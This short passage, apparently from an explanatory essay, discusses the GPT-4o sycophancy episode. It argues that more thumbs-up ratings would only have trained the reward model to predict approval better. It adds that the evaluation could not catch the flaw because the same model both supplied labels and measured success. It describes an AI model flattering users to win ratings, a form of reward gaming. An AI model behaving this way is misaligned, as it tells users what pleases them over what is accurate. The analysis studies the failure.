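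More ratings of the same kind would not have corrected the error. They would have made the reward model even better at predicting which answers earn a thumbs-up. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would change how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The simulations of repeated labelling could not have revealed such a problem, because the model that supplied their labels was also used to measure success.
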